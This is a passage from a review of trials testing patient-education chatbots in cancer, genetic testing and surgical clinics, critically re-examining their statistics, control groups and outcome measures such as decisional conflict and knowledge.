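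Vik succeeded with 49 of 71 women (69%) and the physicians with 46 of 71 (65%, though the paper prints 64%). Bibault and colleagues reported non-inferiority with a very small p-value and a 95% confidence interval from zero to seven points in Vik's favour. That interval is far too narrow for groups of 71, where it should extend about 15 points either side of the estimate. The width would be about right if the researchers counted each woman's answers to 19 items as 19 separate results, which would make the trial look much larger than it was. If the calculation is redone with one result per woman and the same one-sided 5% error rate, Vik could be up to about nine points worse than the physicians, which is only just inside the non-inferiority margin.

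The results for individual items were less favourable. Vik met the margin on 12 of the 21 items. On the other nine, a shortfall larger than the margin remained possible. These nine included the stages and causes of breast cancer and the benefits and side effects of treatment, which many patients most need to understand before a consultation.

The blinding was better than in almost any later trial, because a woman's opinion of chatbots could not affect her ratings. But blinding was possible only because nobody had a conversation. The women did not type questions, so the trial did not test whether Vik could understand them. The 12 questions also came from Vik's own records, and a chatbot is likely to do well on the questions it gets most often. The physicians had to write one answer for everybody, whereas in a clinic they would have adapted it to each woman.

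The trial therefore compared two written information sheets. Besides reading satisfactory answers, patients preparing for a visit have to work out what they don't know, remember what they learn and use it in the consultation. The researchers did not require the women to have an upcoming appointment or test what they had learned. Bibault and colleagues suggested that chatbots could spare patients with minor concerns a visit to the doctor, but they collected no data on visits.

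Randomised trials remained rare for some years. In Talebi Azadboni, Rahmani and Ayatollahi's *Scoping Review of Chatbot‐Based Approaches to Cancer Patient Education* (2026), only one of ten studies from 2014 to 2023 was randomised, and it was about coping with the side effects of chemotherapy. (The ten do not include the Vik trial, so the count is slightly too low.)

### PROSCA: a chatbot on top of the urologist's information

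PROSCA came much closer to preparing patients for real consultations. Urologists at Heidelberg University Hospital developed the scripted chatbot with the software company SAP for men who might have prostate cancer. Two senior urologists wrote or checked its answers.

In *Effectiveness of the Medical Chatbot PROSCA to Inform Patients About Prostate Cancer*, Baumgärtner, Byczkowski and colleagues (2024) enrolled 112 men who came to the clinic because of a raised blood test result or a suspicious examination finding. They randomly assigned 59 men to PROSCA and 53 to the control arm. Nine dropped out, leaving 54 and 49 respectively.

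Usual care in Heidelberg was generous. All the men had consultations before the biopsy, on the day itself and when the results were ready. They could also talk to specialised nurses, and the clinic offered them brochures and the contact details of a national cancer information service. The chatbot group received the same care plus a link to PROSCA, so the trial measured what the chatbot added to that care.

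The main comparison used a single question about how much more information the men felt they needed, with four possible answers from "very high" to "very low". The men answered it at enrolment and again about four weeks later, after hearing their biopsy results.

| Change in need for information | Chatbot group (54 men) | Control group (49 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Fell | 22 (41%) | 13 (27%) |
| Stayed the same | 23 (43%) | 19 (39%) |
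| Rose | 9 (17%) | 17 (35%) |

Baumgärtner and colleagues combined the first two rows and compared the proportions whose need rose. The difference was significant (p = 0.035), and they concluded that PROSCA reduced the need for information. But the result depends on which rows are combined. Comparing the proportions whose need *fell*, which is the more obvious test of that conclusion, gives a p-value of about 0.13.

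The groups also differed at enrolment, when 37% of the chatbot group and 27% of the control group already rated their need as "very high", the top of the scale. These men could not report an increase. Without them, need rose in 9 of 34 men in the chatbot group and 17 of 36 in the control group, a difference that is no longer significant (p ≈ 0.07). By the end, 69% of the chatbot group and 78% of the control group still had a high or very high need, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups this small.

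The biopsy results also complicate the comparison. About half the men learned that they had cancer, which presumably made them want to know more. The proportion with cancer did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.135), but in groups of this size that p-value corresponds to a gap of about 15 percentage points, which is enough to affect the answers.

Even without these problems, a lower need for information would be hard to interpret. It may mean that a man's questions have been answered, or that he has lost interest. A man who learns from the chatbot that he may have to choose between surgery and radiotherapy might well want more information, which would count against the chatbot on this measure. The researchers did not test knowledge. They based their statement that PROSCA improved understanding on its users' opinions; 71% agreed, at least partly, that they had gained substantial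 information about the disease and its treatment.

Although the men's median age was 64, 43 of the 54 in the chatbot group tried the chatbot at least once, and they held 176 conversations in total. About half of the users said they used it most in the days after the biopsy, when they were waiting for results and had no appointment at which to ask questions. Common topics were the purpose of the biopsy, its possible complications and what happens when surgeons remove the prostate. All the users found it easy to use, and 39 of 43 would use it again, although 12 of those 39 agreed only partly. The most common reason for excluding men from the trial was that they lacked a suitable device, so older patients in general might find the chatbot harder to use.

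PROSCA seems to be an acceptable extra source of information during an anxious wait. There is only weak evidence that it left men better informed than the clinic's staff and brochures did.

### A chatbot or a counsellor before genetic testing

Some people inherit a gene variant that greatly raises their risk of cancer, such as a harmful change in *BRCA1* or *BRCA2*. A test can find it, but the result may lead to difficult decisions about preventive surgery and may affect relatives. Patients therefore usually first see a genetic counsellor, who explains what the test can and cannot show, what each kind of result would mean and what the options are afterwards.

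There are too few genetic counsellors to meet the need for hereditary-cancer counselling. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* (Tundealao, Heidt and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that fewer than half of high-risk cancer survivors are referred for testing, and that fewer than 10% of Americans who carry a harmful variant have been tested. The tests have also become more complicated. Rachelle Chambers, a genetic counsellor, told University of Utah Health (2024) that laboratories once looked at a handful of cancer genes and may now analyse 100.

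Much of a first counselling session is the same for everyone, so a scripted chatbot is a natural substitute. In *Metrics Used for the Evaluation of Chatbots Providing Cancer Genetic Risk Assessment*, Scalia, Laprise and colleagues found 14 studies of such chatbots up to 2024. Only two were randomised trials, and only half of the 14 measured anything related to knowledge.

The smaller of the two trials, reported by Al-Hilli, Noss and colleagues (2023) in *ASO Visual Abstract*, took place at the Cleveland Clinic. It included 37 women with newly diagnosed breast cancer who did not meet the US guidelines for genetic testing. They either used a chatbot called GIA (Genetic Information Assistant) or saw a counsellor in person, and could then have a test covering 47 genes.

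Knowledge and satisfaction were similar in the two groups, according to a summary in *Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models* (Kaphingst, Kohlmann and colleagues, 2024). The knowledge questionnaire was specific to breast cancer genetic counselling. BiotechHunter's copy of the trial's registry entry, *Effectiveness of AI Genetic Counseling Program vs In-person Genetic Counseling*, describes the satisfaction survey as measuring satisfaction with the decision on testing, not how much the women liked the chatbot or the counsellor. In older trials, decision aids also barely changed this kind of satisfaction, so the similar scores are weak evidence about the chatbot.

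"Similar" is also a weak finding in a trial this small. With 18 or 19 women in each group, the 95% confidence interval for a difference in average scores extends about two-thirds of a standard deviation either way, so even identical averages would not rule out that women learned noticeably less from the chatbot. Tundealao and colleagues list this trial among those in which chatbots led to testing rates at least comparable with the traditional route, but 37 women are too few to establish that.

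### BRIDGE: 3,073 patients who did not volunteer

The larger trial, BRIDGE, was about access. The team designed it as an equivalence trial to learn whether a chatbot could be another way of offering the service with similar outcomes. "Our goal wasn't to see if the chatbot was better or for worse," the trial's leader, Kimberly Kaphingst, told University of Utah Health.

Software searched the health records of primary care patients at University of Utah Health and NYU Langone Health in New York. It looked for people aged 25 to 60 who had never had cancer but whose family history qualified them for testing. Kaphingst and colleagues randomly assigned 3,073 of them to one of two invitations.

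The control group received a message recommending an appointment with a genetic counsellor, usually by telephone. The chatbot group received a link to a scripted chat covering the same material. In both groups, patients who did not respond got a reminder and up to two phone calls. An assistant rang patients in the chatbot group who wanted the test to confirm before ordering it. In both groups, a saliva kit then arrived by post.

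An ethics board waived the requirement for consent because BRIDGE compared two ways of running a service. The trial was unusually realistic because the patients had not volunteered for a study of chatbots and the analysis included those who ignored the message.

| Outcome | Chatbot (1,554) | Counsellor (1,519) | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
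| Began the chat or booked the appointment | 31.0% | 29.2% | +1.7 (−1.5 to 5.0) | Yes |
| Completed the chat or appointment | 25.7% | 23.8% | +2.0 (−1.1 to 5.0) | Yes |
| Ordered a test | 15.0% | 18.1% | −3.1 (−5.7 to −0.5) | No |
| Completed a test | 12.3% | 13.6% | −1.3 (−3.7 to 1.1) | Yes |

The two main outcomes were completing the chat or appointment, with an equivalence margin of 11 percentage points, and completing a test, with a margin of 5. Both confidence intervals fit inside their margins, but the margins were wide for outcomes this uncommon. With a margin of 11 points, the chatbot could have cut the number of people completing counselling by nearly half and still counted as equivalent. The protocol, *Comparing models of delivery for cancer genetics services*, used different, asymmetric margins in its sample-size calculation, from 8 points worse to 17 better for counselling and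 from 4 worse to 11 better for testing. The overall results also fit inside those margins, so the change does not affect the conclusion.

The low uptake matters more, because people who skip the chat or appointment make the two groups look alike. Three-quarters of each group did so, which means a gap of 5 points among everyone invited could reflect a gap of about 20 points among those who received the information. BRIDGE therefore supports the claim that a health system can send chatbot links instead of appointment invitations and get about as many people tested. It is much weaker evidence that the chatbot and the counsellor have the same effect on the people they inform.

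Significantly fewer people ordered a test in the chatbot group than in the control group, even though slightly more had completed the education. The gap narrowed because 82% of those who ordered a test in the chatbot group completed it, compared with 75% in the control group. At the New York site, 10.6% of people completed a test with the chatbot and 13.0% with the counsellor, and the confidence interval for the difference (−5.6 to 0.7 percentage points) extended beyond the margin.

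Yi, Kaiser-Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Technology and Pretest Genetic Services*, analysed the chat transcripts. Of the 468 people who started the chat, 391 finished it, and 315 of those said they wanted the test. Only 233 people in the whole chatbot group ordered one, so at least 80 who said yes in the chat did not go on to order it. The extra phone call to confirm the decision may have been one of the obstacles.

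Most people took some of the nine opportunities to read more, but only 41 of the 391 typed a question of their own, so for most users the chatbot was more like an interactive leaflet than a conversation. Those who asked a question had about half the odds of choosing the test, and those who opened three or more of the optional explanations had about a third the odds. The extra information may have put people off testing, but people with doubts are also more likely to look for information, and these data cannot separate the two explanations.

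Completed tests are a flawed measure of success. Counselling is meant to help people make an informed choice, and some informed people will decline testing. A chatbot that rushed everyone towards the saliva kit would score very well on this measure, even if it didn't help them make an informed choice.

BRIDGE did not measure knowledge or satisfaction, so it cannot show whether people's choices were informed. Kaphingst told University of Utah Health that the chatbot gave many people enough information. The main evidence for this is that only eight people who started the chat asked to speak to a counsellor. That shows few people sought more help, but not what they had understood. AGILITY, a planned trial of 2,400 primary care patients in Florida, would address this gap. According to a registry entry copied by Syfrah, it will test whether a chatbot is non-inferior to genetic counselling on the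 proportion of people who make an informed choice, whether or not they choose the test.

It is also unclear how much of this education, if any, people need before the test. Kaphingst and colleagues cite the MAGENTA trial, which compared four ways of delivering genetic testing remotely. Test completion was highest in the two groups without individual counselling beforehand. A chatbot may therefore increase testing partly by removing an appointment, regardless of what it explains.

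### The 2026 pilot: an LLM chatbot against a letter

Tundealao and colleagues at the Rutgers Cancer Institute in New Jersey piloted a newer kind of chatbot and found much larger differences. Their chatbot, Alex, uses GPT-4 with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer from material that the team's clinical experts had vetted. The researchers found no incorrect answers in the chat logs, although only 14 people had created an account.

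The participants had survived one of six cancers, including ovarian, bowel and prostate cancer, and national guidelines recommended that they have a genetic test. The control arm received what the researchers called "enhanced usual care", a letter from the medical director of the hereditary cancer programme. This care was enhanced only in that many patients normally get no such letter. The letter told patients that they were eligible for testing and that they and their relatives might have an inherited risk. It also recommended an appointment with a genetic counsellor and gave the clinic's contact details.

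The chatbot group also got a letter, along with access to Alex. The compulsory part before the decision took about ten minutes. Patients could also watch videos, including testimonials from other patients, and ask questions by text or voice. If they wanted the test, they could skip the counselling appointment, and staff posted a kit and helped with the insurance. Alex later notified them when the results were ready.

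The researchers randomised 37 people, then found that nine were ineligible, mostly because they had already had a genetic test. That left 15 in the chatbot group and 13 in the control group.

| Outcome | Chatbot (15) | Letter (13) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a genetic test | 11 | 1 |
| Decisional conflict after six months (0–100, lower is better) | 33.4 | 53.3 |
| Regret about the decision after six months (0–100, lower is better) | 17.5 | 37.1 |
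| Knowledge test (0–10, higher is better) | 4.0 | 3.9 |

If the two approaches were equally effective, a difference in testing this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such trials. But the trial measured the combined effect of the chatbot and easier access to a kit. The chatbot group could order a kit at the end of a ten-minute session, while the control group had to arrange an appointment first. A letter with a kit enclosed might have increased testing nearly as much.

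The gap in decisional conflict is nearly 20 points, or about 0.9 standard deviations. Older decision aids lowered the total score by only about 7 points on average. Tundealao and colleagues gave no p-values because the pilot was too small for firm conclusions, but their test statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.03 for decisional conflict and 0.01 for regret. Chance alone is therefore not the most likely of several possible explanations for the whole difference.

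By the time patients filled in the scale, 11 of the 15 in the chatbot group had their test results, and none showed a harmful variant. Seven were negative and four showed a variant of uncertain significance, a genetic change whose effect on cancer risk is unknown. In the control group, 12 of 13 had been told that they might carry an inherited risk but had not found out whether they did. People who have decided and received mostly good news tend to feel less torn than people who are still wondering. Tundealao and colleagues acknowledge that the additional information and the results could by themselves account for the better scores. The regret scores have the same weakness, since many people in the control group may not yet have made a decision to regret.

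The chatbot group felt much surer about their decision, but the knowledge scores make it less likely that better understanding was the reason. Both groups got about four questions out of ten right, and neither had improved much since the start. (The paper's table gives the average for all patients afterwards as 3.5, which is impossible because the two groups averaged 3.9 and 4.0.) The researchers suggest that people in the control group may have looked up the answers themselves, but with scores this low they cannot have found many.

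Alex may also have encouraged patients to get tested. After early users found it unclear, the team changed its wording from asking whether users wanted testing to calling testing "highly recommended". This was sound advice for these patients and followed national guidelines, but the recommendation by itself could have lowered their decisional conflict. Some early users had found Alex too forceful, and the team added an option to take more time before deciding.

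The pilot's small size adds to these difficulties. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in decisional conflict, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 2.5 to 37 points, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. In a group of 13, one person who scores 90 instead of 25 raises the average by 5 points, which is a quarter of the observed difference.

Randomisation is also less likely to produce balanced groups with so few people. The average age was 61 in the chatbot group and 54 in the control group, and 40% of the chatbot group were retired, compared with 15% of the control group. The researchers did not measure decisional conflict at the start, so nobody can check whether the control group was already more uncertain. Removing nine of the 37 people after randomisation could have unbalanced the groups further, particularly if ordering a kit through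 Alex gave people more opportunity to mention an earlier test.

Tundealao and colleagues chose a sample of about 30 for this pilot to find out whether people would enrol, use Alex and return the surveys, and they mostly did. Detecting the effects that researchers usually plan for on this scale, 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, would require roughly 100 to 175 patients in each group. The team is planning a larger trial across two health systems. That trial could separate the effect of the chatbot from the relief of good news if it measures decisional conflict at the start and again after patients have used Alex but before anyone has a result.

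## Chatbots and personalised text compared with leaflets and booklets

Patients in the Alex pilot received a letter that said they qualified for a genetic test but explained little about it, so almost any explanation would have given the chatbot group an advantage. A trial that gives the comparison group a good leaflet or booklet removes that advantage and tests whether it helps patients to get the facts from a conversation or a personalised text.

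### A chatbot or a booklet for cataract patients

*Effectiveness of an Interactive Consulting System to Enhance Patients' Decision-making*, a trial registered in 2023, compares a mobile LLM chatbot with traditional decision-aid booklets for helping people with cataracts make informed decisions. The two-sentence summary on Epistemonikos, a database of health research, gives no sample size, questionnaire or results. The design is still instructive because a decision-aid booklet is one of the hardest controls for a chatbot to outperform.

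In the Cochrane review, older decision aids raised scores on knowledge tests by about 12 points out of 100 compared with usual care. Suppose cataract patients average 50 with usual care, 62 with a booklet and 65 with the chatbot, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 20. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about this many patients:

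15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

A trial would need 28 patients per group to detect the chatbot's 15-point lead over usual care, and about 700 per group to detect its three-point lead over the booklet. A trial with 100 patients per group would almost certainly show that this chatbot was better than usual care, but would probably find no significant difference from the booklet.

A three-point difference may not matter much anyway. A booklet is cheap and needs no phone, and a clinician can check all of it before patients read it. A clinic would want a good reason to prefer the chatbot, such as a clear gain in understanding, or evidence that people who ignore booklets will use it.

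The result may also depend on whether researchers judge an informed decision by a knowledge test or by the Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS), since a chatbot might do better than a booklet on the first and no better on the second. Cataracts blur people's sight, so small print would put the booklet group at a disadvantage and a small phone screen would do the same to the chatbot group, regardless of any effect of conversation.

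### The same facts in both groups

A leaflet is a fair control only if it covers the same facts as the chatbot and is written for the same readers. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, a randomised, blinded study, compared participants' ratings of a conventional brain-imaging report and an AI-simplified version. The simplified version did much better on clarity, tone, usability and overall impression. But radiologists write conventional reports for other doctors, and the researchers caution that the large effects reflect the different audiences. A plain-language version by a radiologist might have done just as well.

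The gap was much smaller in a trial where both texts were written for patients. *No overall differences in breast cancer patients' perception and comprehension* (2026) reports a double-blind trial in which researchers in Split, Croatia, randomly assigned 133 people with breast cancer to read either Cochrane's own plain-language summaries of two Cochrane reviews or ChatGPT's versions. One review was on exercise during treatment and the other on psychological support. The groups did not differ significantly overall in comprehension, trust, perceived clarity, confidence in their decision or intention to follow the advice.

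The one exception was ChatGPT's summary on psychological support, which left readers more confident in their decision than the original did. The researchers also ran equivalence tests, which supported equivalence for everything except confidence, but they added these tests after the fact, so the evidence is weaker than a trial planned to show equivalence would provide. If an AI-written text does about as well as a good human one, a chatbot's advantage over a good leaflet would have to come mainly from the conversation.

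Giving both groups the same facts is harder when an LLM writes each reply afresh, because no two patients read quite the same text. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can partly solve this if the chatbot answers from the leaflet, because both groups then get their information from the same source. Researchers can also base the knowledge test on the leaflet.

Researchers testing chatbots also need to check the answers for mistakes, because a test of patients' understanding may not reveal them. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* reports a London study in which 121 healthy Bengali or Sylheti speakers read either a machine or a professional translation of a booklet about cancer drugs. The machine translation contained 11 errors that changed the meaning, compared with one in the professional translation. Yet the two groups were equally likely to understand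 the purpose of the treatment. Only 19 of the 121 participants understood it, so the errors had little room to reduce understanding further.

### Reading level, time and timing

The reading level should be similar in both groups, since a clinic could simplify a difficult leaflet without introducing a chatbot. The chatbot's text may be harder to read than the leaflet, as it was in a study of children's anaesthesia.

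*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Chatbot-Based Patient Education* (Ambi, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared a leaflet for parents from the anaesthesia department of King's College Hospital in Dubai with answers from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to the same seven questions. Ten anaesthetists and ten parents judged all three texts. Only the reading order was random, so this was not a randomised trial. The parents read answers the researchers had collected in May 2025 and did not talk to a chatbot themselves. The researchers had asked each chatbot for "parent friendly" answers and kept the first reply.

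| Measure | Hospital leaflet | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading, all seven answers (0–100, higher is easier) | 56.8 | 45.5 | 35.7 |
| Ease of reading, answer on complications | 65.6 | 21.0 | 30.3 |
| Accuracy, rated by anaesthetists (1–10) | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| Completeness, rated by anaesthetists (1–10) | 6.5 | 7.3 | 8.2 |

The ease-of-reading score is based on word and sentence length. By this measure, the leaflet suited readers at the end of secondary school, while the chatbots' answers suited university students. All three were harder than the sixth-grade level (about age 12) that experts recommend. Compared with the leaflet, ChatGPT did worst on complications, which parents need to understand before they consent.

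In Ambi and colleagues' table, the leaflet has the lowest average rating for both accuracy and completeness, yet they write that the anaesthetists rated it highest on both and conclude that clinician-written leaflets remain the most reliable source. None of the differences was significant, and with ten raters only a large one would have been, so the study doesn't show that any of the three texts is more accurate than the others.

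The parents were most often satisfied with ChatGPT's answers, which they found reassuring, and thought the leaflet informative but formal. A reassuring tone helps a worried parent, but it doesn't show that an answer is accurate. According to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, chatbot replies rated more empathetic sometimes agreed less with the scientific consensus and had more potential for harm. Of the 14 studies it covers on doctor-patient communication, 11 evaluated the chatbots' output, and there was little evidence about how that output affected the people who used it.

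A parent in a live conversation with ChatGPT could have asked it to explain the complications more simply. The Dubai study could not measure that benefit, which is the main reason to use a chatbot instead of a leaflet.

Time is harder to match fairly than reading level. If patients spend 20 minutes with a chatbot and three with a leaflet, any gain may come from the extra time. Researchers can give both groups the same amount of time, which helps to isolate the effect of conversation. But a chatbot may work partly because it holds people's attention, and a fixed time would hide that benefit. A clinic deciding what to send its patients would learn more from a trial in which both groups use their material for as long as they like and researchers record the time spent.

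Both groups should also receive their material at the same point before the visit, with the same reminders. If one group gets a chatbot link a week ahead and the other gets a leaflet in the waiting room, only the chatbot group has time to talk to relatives and think of more questions, regardless of the leaflet's quality.

### Breast reconstruction: a well-informed control group

Decision-aid trials in breast reconstruction suggest what a chatbot trial might find if its control group received good written information. A woman who needs a mastectomy may have to decide whether to have reconstruction, whether to use an implant or her own tissue, and whether to have it done immediately or later.

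*Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction* (Jansen, Henskens and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at a hospital in Utrecht that randomly assigned 134 women to standard care alone or with an online decision aid. In standard care, the cancer surgeon or a nurse gave the women leaflets on the types of reconstruction and their advantages, disadvantages and possible complications before they first saw a plastic surgeon. The plastic surgeon then explained the options with photos and drawings and referred them to a website.

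Women in the intervention group received all this plus the decision aid, a week before they saw the plastic surgeon. It took 15 to 20 minutes and included videos, questions to check understanding and exercises to help them work out what they valued. Staff reminded anyone who had not finished it, and every woman completed it. Jansen and colleagues describe no such reminders for the leaflets, so the trial conditions favoured the decision aid.

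| Outcome | Decision aid and standard care | Standard care alone | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisional conflict after the decision (DCS, 0–100) | 17 | 20 | −2.8 (−8.4 to 2.8) |
| Satisfaction with information (0–10) | 9.6 | 9.4 | 0.2 (−0.2 to 0.6) |
| Visit satisfaction (0–10) | 9.6 | 9.5 | 0.15 (−0.3 to 0.6) |
| Length of first consultation (minutes) | 46 | 43 | 2.8 (−2.6 to 8.2) |
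| Decisional conflict one year after surgery | 20 | 25 | −4.9 (−14 to 3.8) |
| Regret one year after surgery (0–100) | 16 | 16 | −0.5 (−7.9 to 6.9) |

None of the differences was significant. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an eight-point difference in decisional conflict, assuming the control group would average 34, as patients in an earlier study had. It averaged 20, below the score for answering "agree" to every statement. To improve by eight points from there, a typical woman would have had to change about five of her 16 answers from "agree" to "strongly agree". This floor effect came largely from the quality of the control group's care.

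Jansen and colleagues suggest that the two approaches were equally effective. The trial doesn't quite support this, because it was a superiority trial and its confidence interval for decisional conflict just includes the eight-point benefit they were looking for. The interval does exclude a 10-point benefit, which Chen and colleagues treat as the smallest that matters to patients.

The average may also hide a benefit to a few women. Scores just after the decision varied more in the control group (standard deviation 18) than in the decision-aid group (12), as they would if the aid had mainly helped the most uncertain women. But a few high scores in the control group could have caused this difference by chance, and a year after surgery the spread was the same in both groups.

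The Utrecht result looks quite different from that of an earlier trial by Sherman and colleagues, which Jansen and colleagues discuss. In that trial, women who used a decision aid scored 8.3 points lower on the DCS after a month than the control group, which averaged 36. The participating hospitals had not standardised the information that control patients received. The decision-aid users therefore averaged roughly 28, which is still more conflicted than the Utrecht women who had no decision aid. The comparison is rough because the trials measured conflict at different times, more of Sherman's patients were considering delayed reconstruction, and 27% of Sherman's patients dropped out. Even so, much of the difference between the two results may be due to what the control groups received rather than the quality of the decision aids.

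Two other trials compared an online decision aid with care that included a leaflet. Ter Stege and colleagues used a typical Dutch information leaflet, and Politi and colleagues used a pamphlet from the American Society of Plastic Surgeons. According to Jansen and colleagues, these trials found improvements in patients' knowledge and preparedness, but no significant difference in decisional conflict, shared decision-making or quality of life.

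After reading a good leaflet, most patients can agree with the DCS statements that they know the options and the risks. Learning more facts raises their score on a knowledge test but hardly changes that answer. In Utrecht the two groups felt almost equally informed, with averages of 18 and 19 on this part of the DCS. Jansen and colleagues did not compare the groups on a knowledge test, so the decision-aid group may have learned more without the trial detecting it. A trial comparing a chatbot with a good leaflet could easily miss a gain in knowledge in the same way if it used only the DCS.

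In another trial described by Jansen and colleagues, Mardinger and colleagues tested interactivity more directly by comparing two decision aids for breast reconstruction, one more interactive than the other. Decisional conflict fell equally with both. This is some evidence that interactivity does little to reduce decisional conflict further, at least in aids that predate LLM chatbots. The trial had no group without a decision aid, so it can't show that either aid caused the fall.

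A trial would need about 250 patients in each group, four times as many as in Utrecht, to detect a difference of 0.25 standard deviations in the total DCS score. That difference is the middle of O'Connor's range for comparisons with another form of support.

In *ChatGPT & Surgeon Synergy*, a trial registered in 2025, women with an appointment to discuss breast reconstruction receive either ChatGPT-generated material about their options or the usual patient education. After the consultation, the patients answer questions about the experience and their satisfaction. The surgeons complete a separate survey, in which they also rate the accuracy and usefulness of ChatGPT's material.

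The result will depend heavily on what "usual patient education" means at the clinic. If it resembles Utrecht's, there will be little room for improvement. If it is a brief conversation, ChatGPT's material may do well simply because it is written down. Apart from some questions on health literacy, the researchers wrote the surveys from scratch, so the scores will be hard to compare with those in other trials. A surgeon who thinks well of the material may rate the consultation more highly for that reason. The trial tests what ChatGPT writes, not whether patients benefit from being able to ask it questions.

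### Neurosurgery: a summary of the patient's own letters

A leaflet describes a typical patient, but an LLM can rewrite a patient's own medical letters in plain language. This gives the patient personalised information without a conversation.

*Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* describes AI-INFOCARE, a trial for which neurosurgeons in Dresden planned to recruit 300 adult outpatients. Before a consultation about treatment, one group would receive plain-language versions, written by AI and checked by medical staff, of documents such as referral letters. The other group would receive usual care alone. The main outcome was the patient's rating of the interaction with the doctor. The researchers also planned to measure the patient's understanding, the length of the consultation and how difficult the doctor found it.

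Reports of what appears to be this trial are mildly favourable. *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Xi, 2026) reports that patients who received plain-language summaries beforehand described better interactions. A few days later, *¿Merece la pena usar la IA para preparar al paciente* (Redacción Médica, 2026) covered a German study, probably the same one. That study found that patients were modestly more satisfied and consultations were shorter, but it did not examine patients' health.

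Shorter consultations would be a notable result because the Cochrane review found no clear effect of decision aids on consultation length, and in Utrecht the decision-aid group's first consultation was, if anything, slightly longer. A summary of the patient's own case may save more time than general information because the doctor would no longer have to explain what the referral letter means.

The higher ratings are harder to interpret because patients who know they have received a summary may feel that the clinic has taken more trouble over them. The only control was usual care, so it is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from personalisation. A general leaflet about slipped discs, for example, might improve the conversation nearly as much.

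Two more groups would help answer that question. One would receive a general leaflet at the same reading level and on the same day as the summaries, to show what personalisation adds. The other would receive a clinician-written summary of their own letters, to show whether it matters if an AI or a clinician writes the summary. The Croatian trial suggests that this might not matter much to patients.

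An LLM can draft a personalised summary in seconds, so whether these summaries work better than a general leaflet could matter a good deal to a clinic. A clinician can check a leaflet once for thousands of patients, but must check every personalised summary separately. If the gain is small, the clinic might do better to spend that checking time on the consultation.

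## Decisional conflict in two surgical clinics: urogynaecology and joint replacement

Two American trials have tested whether a few minutes with an LLM chatbot before seeing a surgeon lowers decisional conflict. Both compared the chatbot with usual care, using the Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS). The trial in a urogynaecology clinic, which treats women's bladder and pelvic floor problems, found no effect. The trial in people with arthritis of the hip or knee has so far published only interim results, several of which favour the chatbot. These findings may not conflict, because both trials were small and they report different parts of the scale.

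### Five minutes with ChatGPT in Hartford

*Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation* (Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton, 2026) reports a trial at Hartford Hospital in Connecticut. Between July and December 2024, the trial randomised 125 patients to use ChatGPT-4o before their visit, after it, or not at all. The women were seeking care for prolapse (in which the womb, bladder or bowel sags into the vagina), incontinence or other urinary symptoms.

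*Use of Artificial Intelligence by Urogynecologic Patients*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the procedure. Each woman was attending her first appointment for the problem. Staff briefly introduced women in the pre-visit group to ChatGPT and told them to ask about the main problem they had come to discuss. They could send up to five follow-up messages in a session of no more than five minutes, then returned to the waiting room. Women could take part in English or Spanish. The entry mentions no prepared prompt or approved documents, so what a woman learned depended largely on what she thought to ask.

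| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Decisional conflict straight after the visit | Low, no significant difference (P = 0.691) |
| Decisional conflict at three months | No significant difference (P = 0.875) |
| Understanding of the diagnosis | Similar |
| Visit satisfaction | Similar |
| Tool satisfaction | Similar |
| Chatbot use at home by three months | More common in the two chatbot groups (P = 0.011) |
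| Reading level of ChatGPT's replies | 11th to 12th grade (about age 16 to 18) |

A P value of 0.691 means that if ChatGPT made no difference, about 69% of such trials would show gaps between the groups at least as large as these. Only four of the 125 women (3.2%) dropped out before the three-month survey, so missing answers are unlikely to have hidden an effect.

The researchers measured understanding more thoroughly than most. According to Syfrah's copy of the registry entry, the patient and the doctor each picked the main diagnosis from a list, and the researchers counted how often they agreed. Patients also identified their treatment options and the plan they had chosen. Doctors rated how well each patient understood, and patients rated themselves. These are sensible checks, but a woman who has just heard her diagnosis from a doctor will usually be able to pick it from a list, whether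 or not she used a chatbot. The checks barely test whether she knows, for example, how often prolapse returns after surgery.

That gap matters because a pre-visit tool can teach patients something without changing how they feel about their decision. In *Prolapse Education Video for Patient Satisfaction*, Santayana, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 37 women to watch either a video about prolapse or nothing before their first visit. Scores on a prolapse knowledge test rose by 2.69 points in the video group and 1.13 in the control group (P = 0.03). The groups had no major difference in decisional conflict and were almost equally satisfied with their decision. If ChatGPT had a similar effect on knowledge in Hartford, the trial there could easily have missed it.

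The registry entry gives understanding as the primary aim and lists the DCS last among five primary outcomes, while the published abstract gives decisional conflict as the objective. Such a change is worrying when researchers promote the one outcome that came out well, but decisional conflict did not improve in this trial.

### Home use and hard words

The only significant difference was that, by three months, home use of a chatbot was more common among the women who had tried ChatGPT at the clinic. Nearly all the women (98.8%) had never previously used a chatbot for a medical question, so five minutes of practice may have been enough to start a habit. The home use also makes the three-month result a little more informative, because the chatbot groups had more exposure by then than the clinic session alone, and their decisional conflict was still no lower.

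In a repeat of the trial today, more of the usual-care group would probably arrive having already asked a chatbot.

ChatGPT's replies were five or six grades above the sixth-grade reading level that experts recommend for patients. About 7% of the women had not finished high school. They could have asked for simpler language, but someone using a chatbot for the first time, with only a handful of messages and five minutes, may not think to ask.

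### What the after-visit group adds

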